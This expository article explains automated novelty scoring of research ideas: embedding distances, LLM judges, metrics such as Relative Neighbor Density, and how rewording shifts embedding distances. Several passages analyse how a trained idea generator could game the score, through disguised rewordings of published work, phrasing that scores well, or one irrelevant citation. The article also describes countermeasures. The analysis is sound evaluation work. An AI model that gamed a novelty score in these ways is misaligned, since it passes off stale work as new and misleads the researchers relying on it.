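# Automated novelty scoring by embeddings and language-model judges

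## What a novelty score measures

Automated novelty scoring uses software to estimate how new a piece of research is. The software compares a text, often a title and a paragraph or two describing an idea, with earlier work and returns a *novelty score*, which can be a number, a grade or a yes-or-no verdict. Specialists in research statistics have long computed such scores for published papers. Demand has grown because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write research ideas far faster than experts can read them.

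Usually, a *generator*, in most cases a language model, produces the ideas, and a scorer compares each one with a *reference pool*, the earlier texts that count as already known. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 "AI scientist" pipelines, which generate research ideas and sometimes also run the experiments and write the paper. Almost all of them include some kind of novelty check.

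### Three uses of a score

Errors in a novelty score matter least when the score is only reported, as when someone builds an idea generator and publishes the average novelty of its ideas. A wrong figure then affects little beyond a table in a paper. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for idea generators, computes its figure by giving a weight of 0.7 to the idea's similarity to papers found through a search engine and 0.3 to a language model's estimate.

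Errors in a novelty score matter more when the score is used to filter ideas. AI Scientist, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues surveyed, searches the literature for up to ten rounds and discards any idea it has not found to be novel by then. Another, CoI-Agent, returns a rejected idea to the generator along with the paper that led to the rejection, and repeats this until a version passes. Suppose a check passes every novel idea and wrongly passes 5 per cent of stale ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 900 of them stale, it passes 100 novel ideas and 45 stale ones, so nearly a third of the ideas that pass are stale despite the low error rate. That share rises with the proportion of stale ideas the generator produces.

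The third use is training, in which developers adjust the generator so that high-scoring ideas become more likely. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a small language model for ideas that differed from related papers found online. The model's average novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06 without any human labels. However, the 5 per cent in the example above does not stay fixed during training. If some turn of phrase makes stale ideas score well, training makes that phrase more common. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, warn that pipelines could optimise for something that only looks novel.

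Some developers plan for generators that learn to exploit the score. *TIGER* (2026), a method for training a generator to suit a particular researcher's taste, subtracts a penalty when an idea largely repackages existing work. It also rewrites each idea in neutral prose before scoring it for taste, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. These precautions would be excessive for a score used only to report results. A score's accuracy on ideas that nobody has optimised for it is therefore weak evidence that it is fit for training.

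### New relative to what

Liu and Zhai start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work. The same text can correctly be judged novel against one body of work and not novel against another. Liu and colleagues use this fact to test novelty checks. They disguise published papers as new proposals and run each one, unchanged, through a check twice, first with the source paper in the pool of prior work and then without it. The correct answer is "not novel" the first time and "novel" the second.

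According to *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025), no knowledge base covers every discipline and period, so almost every measure captures only local novelty. When earlier work is missing from the comparison pool, the score is inflated. The pool also needs a cutoff date, because a test of whether an idea was new in 2015 must exclude later work. This is easy with a list of papers but hard with a language model, which has memorized an unknown amount of the literature. For their disguised papers, Liu and colleagues chose work that first appeared after March 2026, later than the training data of the models they tested.

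An idea can be new because it contains a new element or because it combines known elements in a new way. Zhao and Zhang illustrate the first with the virus SARS-CoV-2, unknown to science before 2019, and the second with the computer mouse, which joined electronics to the existing trackball. Many scorers favour one kind over the other, and this preference is sometimes unstated. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, use a five-point scale built from machine-learning reviews. The scale gives a 3, "somewhat novel", to new combinations of known approaches, which, read literally, would include the mouse. It reserves 4 and 5 for ideas with aspects absent from existing work.

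### What scholars mean by originality

Scholars asked to pick out original work do not share that ranking or agree on another. *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard, 2004) analysed 71 interviews with people who judged applications for five fellowship competitions. Sociologists of science had mostly defined originality as new findings and new theories. The panellists' 217 mentions of originality fell into seven kinds. New results made up 4 per cent of the mentions. The largest kind, at 31 per cent, was a new approach, meaning a fresh question, perspective or argument about a subject that others may have studied at length.

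The disciplines differed, as the percentages of mentions in each group show:

| What is original | Humanities | History | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33 | 43 | 18 |
| Data or sources | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| Theory | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Topic | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Method | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| Understudied region or period | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Results | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Humanists valued new approaches and new material, historians valued new approaches above all, and social scientists valued new methods. Guetzkow and colleagues call these differences suggestive, because the groups were small and one person could supply several mentions. The panellists rarely mentioned results, perhaps because they were judging mainly proposals. Idea generators also produce proposals, so this setting is closer to automated scoring than a study of finished papers would be.

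Panellists in these interviews often valued combinations. Mentions of new connections, linked ideas, synthesised literatures, multiple sources and multiple methods make up 52 of the 217, almost a quarter. A historian who asks a new question of a familiar archive will use mostly the same vocabulary as earlier work on it, so a scorer that looks for unfamiliar content may well miss what the panel admired. The claim-by-claim checker that Liu and colleagues propose also favours some kinds of novelty over others. Its numerical score gives a new problem a weight of 0.4 and a new resource, such as a dataset, only 0.1. They present the weights as suited to AI research and adjustable for other fields, and a humanities panel would surely want to adjust them.

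Human ratings of "originality" may partly reflect a judgement of the person, which no comparison of texts can supply. In 99 of 240 mentions of original or unoriginal work, the panellists linked originality to the applicant's character. They saw original applicants as courageous or independent, and unoriginal ones as lazy or trendy.

### Quality, surprise and variety

An idea can be new without being good. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a case in which developers raised a generator's novelty control from 1.0 to 4.0. Rated novelty rose from 6.4 to 7.3, while rated feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9. A single overall score would have hidden this tradeoff, so careful evaluators ask about novelty and quality separately. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses one prompt for quality, with an instruction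 to ignore novelty, and others for novelty. Human reviewers separate the two less well, and their novelty ratings also reflect their view of a paper's quality.

Novelty also differs from surprise. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) call something novel if memory holds no record of it, and surprising if it contradicts a prediction. A locked car door surprises a driver who has just pressed the unlock button, even though the driver has seen locked doors before. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes a memory game in which players come to expect a new card every turn. When an old card reappears, novelty falls and surprise rises. In research, an experiment is novel but unsurprising if it confirms what everyone assumed but nobody had tested. Some measures nevertheless define novelty as violated expectation, and Zhao and Zhang note that a paper's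 novelty then depends on the reader.

"Novelty" can also mean variety among a generator's own outputs. *ExTra* (2026), a method for training language models to explore, gives a "novelty" reward for correct answers that differ from answers already stored for the same problem. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar method that penalizes ideas for sharing words with ideas from the previous round of training, and uses a better name for it, diversity reward. Neither method compares outputs with the literature, so ideas that all differ from one another may still all have been published already. One pipeline in the survey by Liu and colleagues, built by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, checks for variety and for prior publication separately. It first removes near-duplicates within a batch, which cuts about 4,000 ideas to 200, and later searches for matching published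 work.

### The basic tools

Most distance-based scores rely on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real lists run to hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say an idea gets (3, 4) and an earlier paper gets (4, 3). *Cosine similarity* multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

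(3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

*Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine similarity. Here it is 0.04, so the two texts' vectors point in almost the same direction. A paper at (4, −3) would have similarity 0 and distance 1.

Because a pool contains many papers, a novelty score needs a rule for combining the idea's distances to them. The training experiment described above averaged the idea's similarity to four retrieved papers and gave the reward whenever the average was below 0.5. An idea with similarity 0.96 to one paper and 0.2 to each of the other three would average 0.39 and receive the full reward, despite being a near-copy of the first paper. Similarities to papers retrieved for the same topic will seldom differ this much, but the example shows that an average can hide a single close match.

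An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to assess an idea's novelty. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) prints a typical prompt. The model plays an ambitious doctoral student and harsh critic, reads the idea with the titles and abstracts of the ten most relevant papers, and answers True if none of them overlaps significantly with it. This is *pointwise* judging, in which the model assesses one idea at a time. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) compares it with *pairwise* judging, in which the model sees two ideas and picks the more novel one. A *prior-art check* adds a search to determine whether any earlier work already contains the idea.

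*AUROC*, one of two accuracy measures that recur in tests of these tools, is the chance that a score ranks a random novel item above a random non-novel one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two novel ideas score 0.9 and 0.6 and two old ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the novel idea scores higher in three of the four possible novel-old pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

*Macro-F1* suits verdicts that come in categories. For each category, F1 combines precision (how many of the items placed there belong there) with recall (how many of the items that belong there the scorer found), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. If a judge calls everything novel in a set of 90 novel ideas and 10 old ones, it is right 90 per cent of the time, but its F1 is about 0.95 for "novel" and 0 for "not novel", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. Schopf and Färber have good reason to prefer this measure, since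 just 75 of the 1,381 ideas in their benchmark belong to the lowest category and a judge could ignore that category while losing almost no accuracy.

### One idea in three forms

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks. Suppose the pool contains the paper that introduced it, and a generator submits these three proposals.

| Form | Proposal | What a good score should do |
|---|---|---|
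| Copied | At each training step, switch off a random share of the network's units, so that no unit comes to rely on particular others. | Fall to the bottom of the scale |
| Reworded | Stochastic cohort silencing: every update runs on a randomly thinned version of the model, which prevents brittle partnerships among its components. | Fall just as far as for the copy |
| Extended | Switch off units at random, and set the share for each layer by how much that layer's output changed at the previous step. | Land higher, with credit for the added rule only, if no paper in the pool contains that rule |

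The copied proposal is an example of *surface redundancy*, which repeats an earlier text in the same or similar words. The disguised proposal is an example of *conceptual redundancy*, which repeats the idea in text that no longer resembles its source. Since both proposals contain the same idea, any difference between their scores is due to wording. Liu and colleagues make this difference hard for a scorer to avoid in their most heavily disguised proposals, which start from a different theoretical angle. They also require that at most 2 per cent of a disguised proposal's six-word sequences appear in the original.

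A proposal that extends earlier work is the most common case in real research and the most awkward for a yes-or-no check. Rejecting it discards the new rule, while passing it without comment hides the fact that it builds on dropout. Liu and colleagues test this case with 100 hybrids, each made by inserting the main contribution of an earlier paper into a novel proposal. They count a response as correct if it passes the proposal and names the earlier paper.

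## Scoring by distance from a body of literature

A distance-based scorer turns each of the three dropout proposals into an embedding and measures its distance from the embeddings of earlier papers. Proposals with fewer close neighbours get higher scores. The method needs no expert labels and gives the same score every time it runs, but it assumes that texts far apart in the embedding space contain different ideas.

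### Choosing and embedding the texts

Anyone building such a scorer has to choose a comparison pool, and these pools vary widely in size. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* uses about 25.4 million papers from the biomedical database PubMed and 2.6 million from the preprint server arXiv. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, compare each article only with those published in the previous two years in 44 journals from one field. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, study education grants from the US National Science Foundation and compare each proposal with earlier ones funded by the same division. A narrow pool keeps the comparison relevant, but a theory taken from psychology will score as novel in a pool that contains no psychology.

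Most scorers embed only titles and abstracts, which are easy to obtain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SC4ANM*, object that the content relevant to a paper's novelty is spread across its sections. They tested which sections best allow language models to predict reviewers' novelty ratings. The introduction, results and discussion together worked best, while the full text gave no significant results. Predicting ratings is a different task from measuring distance, and the objection matters less for idea generators, which often produce only a paragraph or two.

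Longer text does not always give a clearer signal. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto, 2021) compared the embedding distance between two papers' titles with a distance based on how many references the papers share. The correlation was 0.44 for titles of ten words or fewer and 0.20 to 0.26 for longer ones.

Older scorers embed a text by averaging the vectors of its words. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, trained a model on the titles and abstracts of 23 million papers to represent each word as 300 numbers, then averaged these over all the words in a paper. Averaging discards word order, so "stress causes illness" and "illness causes stress" get identical embeddings. The model also drops every word that occurs fewer than five times in the collection, and it lacks about a quarter of the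 keywords in the Web of Science database. This is a problem for measuring novelty because newly coined terms are likely to be that rare. SPECTER2, which Safari and Babaei use, was built for scientific documents and was also trained on the citations between them.

Yin and colleagues also checked their distances against shared references. The correlation was 0.22 overall, ranging from 0.08 in biology to 0.23 in physics. Shared references are only a rough guide to similarity, so a close match was unlikely, but the differences between fields suggest that the same distance may mean less in one discipline than in another.

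### Turning distances into a score

Let d(i, j) be the cosine distance between an idea i and an earlier text j. The simplest score is the distance to the single nearest text:

novelty(i) = the smallest d(i, j) over all texts j in the pool

If novelty is scored by distance to the nearest text, an exact copy of anything in the pool scores 0. Yin and colleagues generalize this score by sorting an idea's distances to all earlier papers and taking a chosen percentile, with the nearest text as the 0th. In a pool of 20 million papers, 2 million lie closer to the idea than its 10th-percentile distance. A score at that percentile therefore shows how remote the idea is from the bulk of science, and would barely change if someone had already published it. Yin and colleagues nevertheless use the 10th percentile when they compare their measure with others.

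A common alternative averages over the k nearest texts, here numbered 1 to k:

novelty(i) = [d(i, 1) + d(i, 2) + … + d(i, k)] / k

Safari and Babaei set k at 10. *Historical Dissimilarity*, a score by Su and colleagues that *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* uses for comparison, sets k at 5 and replaces cosine distance with straight-line distance. Averaging makes the score less dependent on one stray text, but it sometimes hides a single close match.

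Su and colleagues also combine Historical Dissimilarity with two quantities from recent literature:

Overall Novelty = Historical Dissimilarity × Contemporary Impact / Contemporary Dissimilarity

Contemporary Dissimilarity is the mean distance to the five nearest recent abstracts, and Contemporary Impact is the average number of citations those five have received. Overall Novelty is highest for ideas that are far from old work and close to popular new work. With a Historical Dissimilarity of 0.8 and an average of 20 citations, Overall Novelty is 40 if Contemporary Dissimilarity is 0.4, and 80 if it is 0.2. An idea that repeats last year's most popular papers could therefore score very high. This may be useful for spotting timely topics, but a check for prior work should give such an idea a low score.

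Gao and colleagues average over the entire pool of N earlier proposals:

novelty(i) = 1 − [cos(i, 1) + cos(i, 2) + … + cos(i, N)] / N

where cos is cosine similarity. This score can hardly detect copying. Suppose an idea has an average similarity of 0.30 to 1,000 earlier texts, and so a novelty of 0.700. Adding an exact copy of the idea to the pool lowers its novelty only to 0.699. The score is better understood as a measure of how typical a proposal is of its division.

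Shibayama and colleagues dispense with the pool and measure the distances among the papers that an article cites. Their reasoning is that an article combining remote sources probably combines remote ideas. An article with N references has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of them, and

novelty = the q-th percentile of d(a, b) over all pairs of references a and b

An article with 32 references, the average in the study's data, has 496 pairs of references. The most distant pair (q = 100) matched scientists' own ratings of newness better than the median pair did, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.07 when titles were used as the text. Both correlations are weak, but the direction makes sense, since one unusual combination can be enough to make a paper new. Using the most distant pair also lets an author, or a generator that writes its own reference list, raise the score by citing a single irrelevant paper.

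The distance among a paper's references partly reflects the paper's breadth. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, identified papers that later authors cite as self-contained components, a group that includes many reviews and software tools. The references in these papers are more distant from one another than average, by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect is tiny, but a review should not score as any more novel because it covers a wide area.

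Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers Using the Latent Distances*, apply the same principle to the standard subject terms that index biomedical papers. They compute a distance for every pair of terms, label the most distant 10 per cent of pairs novel, and score a paper by the share of its pairs that are novel. Papers that experts had tagged as novel averaged 0.138, against 0.135 for matched papers without a tag. The gap was wider for papers tagged as presenting an interesting hypothesis, which averaged 0.157 against 0.135.

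### Dense fields and growing pools

Raw distances are hard to compare across fields. In a specialised field whose papers share most of their vocabulary, the typical distance to the nearest earlier paper might be 0.05, while in a field with more varied vocabulary it might be 0.20. An idea at distance 0.10 gets the same score in both fields, even though it is unusually far from existing work in the first and unusually close to it in the second. A funder who ranked proposals from both fields by raw distance would mostly favour those from the second.

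Time causes a similar problem. Adding papers to a pool can lower the distance to the nearest text, or the mean distance to the k nearest, but can never raise either. The average paper will therefore appear less novel as the literature grows, even if authors are just as inventive. The mean distance to the whole pool does not automatically shrink as papers are added, but it shifts when the mix of texts changes. In the data of Gao and colleagues, one division's average falls from above 0.85 in the early 1990s to about 0.70 after the mid-2000s. Part of the fall may come from the pool growing, since the data begin in 1990 and the earliest proposals had few predecessors to be compared with.

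Safari and Babaei deal with growth by standardizing within each publication year:

z(i) = (novelty of i − mean novelty in that year) / standard deviation in that year

The raw distances across the whole data set average 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.015. In a year with those same figures, an article at 0.090 would get a z-score of 2, meaning two standard deviations above that year's average. Safari and Babaei acknowledge that standardizing by year sets every year's mean to zero, so the score cannot show whether the field as a whole grew more or less novel. It can show only whether one group of articles moved relative to another.

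One study uses this score to compare articles by the country of the first author's institution. After 2022, the scores of articles from countries where English is not dominant fell by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 7 percentile points, relative to those from English-dominant countries. They had started out 0.20 higher, so the gap narrowed. Since embeddings reflect language as well as ideas, the shift could come from changes in what these authors studied or only in how they wrote their abstracts.

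Standardizing within a field works the same way, but someone must first decide where each field begins and ends, and interdisciplinary ideas fit badly. A different remedy is to compare an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The *local outlier factor*, a standard statistic for finding unusual data points, does this with a ratio. For each text j, let D(j) be the distance to its k-th nearest text. Then:

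reach(i, j) = the larger of d(i, j) and D(j)

r(i) = the mean of reach(i, j) over the k texts nearest to i

local outlier factor of i = the mean of r(i) / r(j) over the same k texts

r measures how sparse a text's surroundings are. Using D(j) as a minimum distance keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large when texts nearly coincide. A factor of 1 means that the idea's surroundings are as sparse as its neighbours', and a factor of 2 means they are roughly twice as sparse. If every distance in a field doubles, the factor stays the same. One of the scores in Liu and Zhai's benchmark is a version by Jeon and colleagues that embeds only titles.

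### Relative Neighbor Density

*Relative Neighbor Density*, the score that *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* introduces, makes the same comparison but replaces the ratio with a rank. It starts by finding the idea's P nearest papers. For the idea, and then for each of those papers, it computes

ND = the mean cosine distance to the Q nearest papers

The abbreviation stands for "neighbor density", which is misleading, because a high ND means that a text's surroundings are sparse. The score is a percentile rank:

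score(i) = 100 × (number of the P neighbours whose ND is no greater than the idea's) / P

A small example with P = 3 and Q = 2 shows the steps. Suppose the idea's two nearest papers lie at distances 0.20 and 0.24, so its ND is 0.22. Its three neighbours have these distances to their own nearest papers:

| Text | Two nearest distances | ND | No greater than 0.22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour A | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.12 | Yes |
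| Neighbour B | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Neighbour C | 0.28, 0.32 | 0.30 | No |

Two of the three neighbours have surroundings at least as crowded as the idea's, so the score is 66.7. In a denser field where every distance was a tenth as large, the score would still be 66.7, but the idea's mean distance would fall from 0.22 to 0.022.

A rank discards the size of the difference. If the idea's ND in this example rises to 0.30, its score reaches 100 and stays there however remote the idea becomes. But the average ratio of the idea's ND to its neighbours' keeps growing, from 1.7 at an ND of 0.30 to 3.4 at 0.60. In Liu and Zhai's tests, Relative Neighbor Density often reaches this ceiling, where it cannot separate a distant idea from a very distant one.

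The published settings are P = 100 and Q = 50. A small P makes the score noisy. If the neighbours were a random sample, the score's standard error at a true rank of 50 would be 5 points with 100 neighbours and 16 with 10. Accuracy rose considerably between P = 10 and P = 50 and only slightly after that. Too small a Q makes each ND unreliable, while too large a Q blurs the local differences that the score is meant to capture. With the published settings, scoring one idea takes 101 database searches, one for the idea and one for each neighbour.

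*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* also offers a proof that the scores follow the same distribution in every field. It assumes that an idea's ND comes from the same distribution as its neighbours', which makes its percentile rank equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, whatever the field. This assumption can hold for a field's papers taken together, but not for the novel and non-novel papers separately, because both groups would then get the same spread of scores and the measure would be useless. The proof therefore does not show that equally novel ideas get equal scores in different fields, which a comparison across fields requires.

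### Testing the score without expert labels

To test the score without paying experts, *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* takes its labels from where and when papers appeared. In computer science, the novel examples are 80 papers that the 2024 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, chose for special presentation and whose novelty the chairs had praised. The non-novel examples are the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2020. In medicine, 66 articles that *Nature Medicine* published between August 2024 and February 2025 count as novel, and its 99 most cited articles of the past 15 years count as non-novel. A mixed set combines the novel medical papers with the non-novel computer science papers. These are the AUROC values:

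| Score | Computer science | Medicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Neighbor Density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Mean distance to the 100 nearest papers | 0.851 | 0.757 | 0.395 |
| Historical Dissimilarity | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Overall Novelty | 0.584 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

Within a single field, comparing an idea with its neighbours helps little. The plain mean over 100 papers does slightly better in computer science and slightly worse in medicine. With samples this small, an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so neither difference means much. The case for Relative Neighbor Density therefore depends on the mixed set, where Historical Dissimilarity scores 0.362, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

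The mixed set is badly designed. Every novel paper in it is medical and every non-novel paper is about computer science, so a program that recognised only the field would get a perfect AUROC of 1. The AUROC of 0.362 means that the medical papers tend to have smaller raw distances than the computer science papers, even though they are the ones labelled novel. This confirms that raw distances are not comparable between fields. But the opposite mixture, with novel computer science papers and non-novel medical ones, would probably have made Historical Dissimilarity look better than it is. A better test would include novel and non-novel papers from both fields.

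Publication dates are a more serious problem because they affect all three sets. Every novel example comes from 2024 or 2025, and every non-novel example is older. A novelty score that returned only the year of publication would achieve an AUROC of 1 on all three, beating every method in the table.

This information can enter Historical Dissimilarity directly through its comparison pool, which covers 2011 to 2021 in the experiment. The old computer science papers fall inside that period, alongside their contemporaries and many of their imitators, while the new ones appeared at least two years after it ended. This window cannot fully explain the score's performance, since the mean over 100 papers does about as well without it.

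Relative Neighbor Density may be measuring how much literature has grown up around a text since it appeared, which depends on the text's age and popularity. One of its non-novel examples is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A plot of the embeddings shows a dense cluster around this paper and sparser surroundings for its neighbours. Much of that cluster must be later work that the paper inspired, and a paper from 2024 has had no time to attract such a following. Choosing the most cited papers as the non-novel examples makes this contrast as large as possible.

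The labels are defensible in the sense that proposing the transformer today would not be novel and should score low. The test gives some reason to think that Relative Neighbor Density can flag ideas in heavily studied areas. A pipeline that filters generated ideas has a harder task, because its candidates are all equally recent and it must separate a fresh idea from a minor variation on last year's work. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* acknowledges that its old papers may be too easy to tell apart, and names recently rejected papers and incremental work as harder cases. Testing those cases would require novel and derivative papers from the same months, scored against a pool of papers that all appeared earlier. Liu and Zhai scored papers from two consecutive years of one conference against earlier work only. Relative Neighbor Density separated the papers that reviewers rated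 high on novelty from those rated low little better than chance, though such ratings are also flawed.

### New words and improbable text

The oldest measure based on word statistics counts a paper as novel if it contains a word, or a sequence of words, that no earlier paper used. Yin and colleagues built a version for comparison, treating the vocabulary of 1998 to 2002 as already known, and found 1.4 million new words in 1.2 million later papers. The approach works well for the name of a new chemical compound, but it fails on the dropout proposals. It would credit the reworded version for the phrase "stochastic cohort silencing". It might give no credit to the extended version, which can describe its new rule using only familiar terms.

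*Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The model assigns a probability p to each word given the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = exp(−[ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word n)] / n)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, and 100 if it gives every word a probability of one in a hundred. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five language models to compute the perplexity of more than 2 million papers' abstracts. The papers appeared just after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists considered surprising had higher average perplexity than papers they considered unsurprising. The models also ranked papers in nearly the same order, with correlations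 of at least 0.93. In the humanities, however, the work with the lowest perplexity was the most cited and celebrated.

To check that perplexity reflects meaning and not phrasing, Zhang and Evans replaced more and more words in the abstracts with synonyms. The change in perplexity levelled off at less than half a standard deviation. They describe this as marginal, but it is large enough to matter in a ranking. If scores followed a bell curve, a rise of half a standard deviation would move a paper from the middle to about the 69th percentile. Garbled text also has high perplexity, so the measure is safer for published abstracts than for the raw output of a generator. Because the training data serve as the pool, adding a missing paper requires retraining the model.

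Divergent Semantic Integration, a measure from creativity research, averages the distances between the words within a text, on the theory that original writing connects remote concepts. Culbert, Kenett and Mayr (2025), in *Originality in scientific titles and abstracts can predict citation count*, applied it to 99,557 scientific titles and abstracts and found differences between fields and a slight rise over time. Shibayama and colleagues had tried a similar calculation on the words in a paper's own title, abstract or keywords, and found mostly insignificant, sometimes negative, correlations with scientists' ratings of newness. Such scores use no earlier literature, so they cannot reflect whether an idea is already published. The dropout proposal, for example, would receive the same score today as it would have on the day before the original paper appeared.

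## What rewording does to embedding distance

Suppose a generator submits the reworded dropout proposal to a scorer whose pool contains the original paper. How much the rewording raises the novelty score depends on both the scoring rule and the embedding model, because some rules would give even an exact copy an almost normal score, while others would give it a low one.

### How much a disguise can gain

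Let s be the original paper and i the reworded proposal. If the score is the distance to the nearest text, then

novelty(i) ≤ d(i, s)

because s is one of the texts in the pool. An exact copy scores 0, so rewording can gain at most d(i, s), and less if another paper lies even closer. It pays only where the embedding model fails to recognise the match. That failure need not be large. In Safari and Babaei's data, an article's mean distance to its ten nearest predecessors averaged 0.060, so a rewording that moved a text by 0.06 could make an old idea look like an ordinary new article.

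If the score is a mean over the k nearest texts, the original counts for only 1/k of it. Take an idea whose 50 nearest papers lie at an average distance of 0.25, the farthest of them at 0.30. Adding an exact copy of the idea to the pool pushes out that farthest paper, and the mean becomes

(50 × 0.25 − 0.30 + 0) / 50 = 0.244

Prior publication lowers the idea's novelty score by 0.006. Hiding the match can raise the score by at most that amount, so a copier has little reason to hide it. With k = 5 and the same average and farthest distance, the match would lower the score by 0.06.

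Rewording also changes a text's distance from all the other papers, and averaging those distances does not protect against this. If the rewording lies 0.02 from the original, the geometry of angles allows a paper 0.25 from the original to lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.40 from the rewording. A shift in a random direction would leave that paper at about 0.265, since random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A distance close to 0.40 requires a shift directly away from the paper, which rarely happens by chance but might result from training on the score. In all these cases, the nearest-text score stays at or below 0.02.

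Relative Neighbor Density starts from a mean over 50 papers, so it shares this weakness. An exact copy has the same embedding as its original, so it gets nearly the rank the original would get. A copy of an obscure paper in a sparse area could therefore score close to 100. Ranks can also magnify small shifts. If 40 of an idea's 100 neighbours have ND values between 0.24 and 0.26, a rewording that raises the idea's own ND from 0.24 to 0.26 adds 40 points to its score. The local outlier factor, which uses a ratio, would rise by only about 8 per cent.

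### Same meaning, different words

Meaning and wording usually change together, which makes it hard to test which one embeddings follow. People reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly all the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated the two by pairing each of 20 statements with four variants: the same meaning in similar words, the same meaning in different words, and the opposite meaning in each kind of wording. Nine configurations of common embedding models distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. Their AUROCs for distinguishing the same meaning from the opposite ranged from 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.815.

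The models encode some meaning. When Frias held the amount of shared vocabulary constant, reversing a statement usually moved its embedding more than paraphrasing it did. In natural writing, however, differences in vocabulary outweigh this effect. In all 180 comparisons, a full restatement moved the embedding between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far as a reversal did. Two instructions that were identical except that one began "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The test used only 80 pairs and one annotator, so the ranges are rough.

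In novelty scoring, a thoroughly reworded copy may therefore land farther from the original than a paper that contradicts it. A proposal that reverses an accepted finding could be very original but might score as a near-duplicate. Frias audited a working filter meant to catch rewrites that alter an instruction, and it missed all 56 altered instructions. The filter's similarity score was worse at picking out changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" for "must", than negations.

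Correcting the similarity for the number of shared words did barely better than guessing on texts written separately from those used to fit the correction. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on the fitting texts and 0.533 on the separate ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets, as it presumably would between journal abstracts and a generator's proposals.

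Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used a test in which models choose among three sentences that differ by negations and antonyms. Older models scored 33.3 per cent, the same as guessing, and newer general-purpose ones averaged 58.6 per cent. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Recent embedding models almost always passed when the misleading sentence named a different person or thing. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Research ideas often differ in these ways. Newer models take word order into account, unlike averages of word vectors, but they may still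 place "stress causes illness" and "illness causes stress" very close together.

Paraphrase also changes the ordering of similarities, which matters for any score based on ranks or nearest neighbours. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, had a language model rewrite the texts in nine standard English test sets and measured how well embedding similarity then correlated with human ratings. The correlation fell by an average of 3.9 points out of 100, with drops of 1.7 to 5.1 points for the five models tested. Larger size did not reduce the loss in one model, whose 8-billion-parameter version lost 5.0 points and whose 0.6-billion version lost 4.2. Some of the loss may reflect real changes in meaning, since a language-model judge rated the rewrites 4.26 out of 5 for preserving it.

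None of these tests translates an idea into another discipline's vocabulary, as "stochastic cohort silencing" does with dropout. Such a translation should be harder to match to the original than an ordinary paraphrase, since a paraphraser usually keeps the technical terms, and those terms probably account for much of a paper's closeness to its field.

### What experts count as the same idea

Opposite meanings and paraphrases are extreme cases. Two proposals more often share some parts and differ in others, and an expert has to decide which parts matter. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 engineers and four design problems, such as designing a measuring cup for blind people. A language model wrote 100 ideas for each problem.

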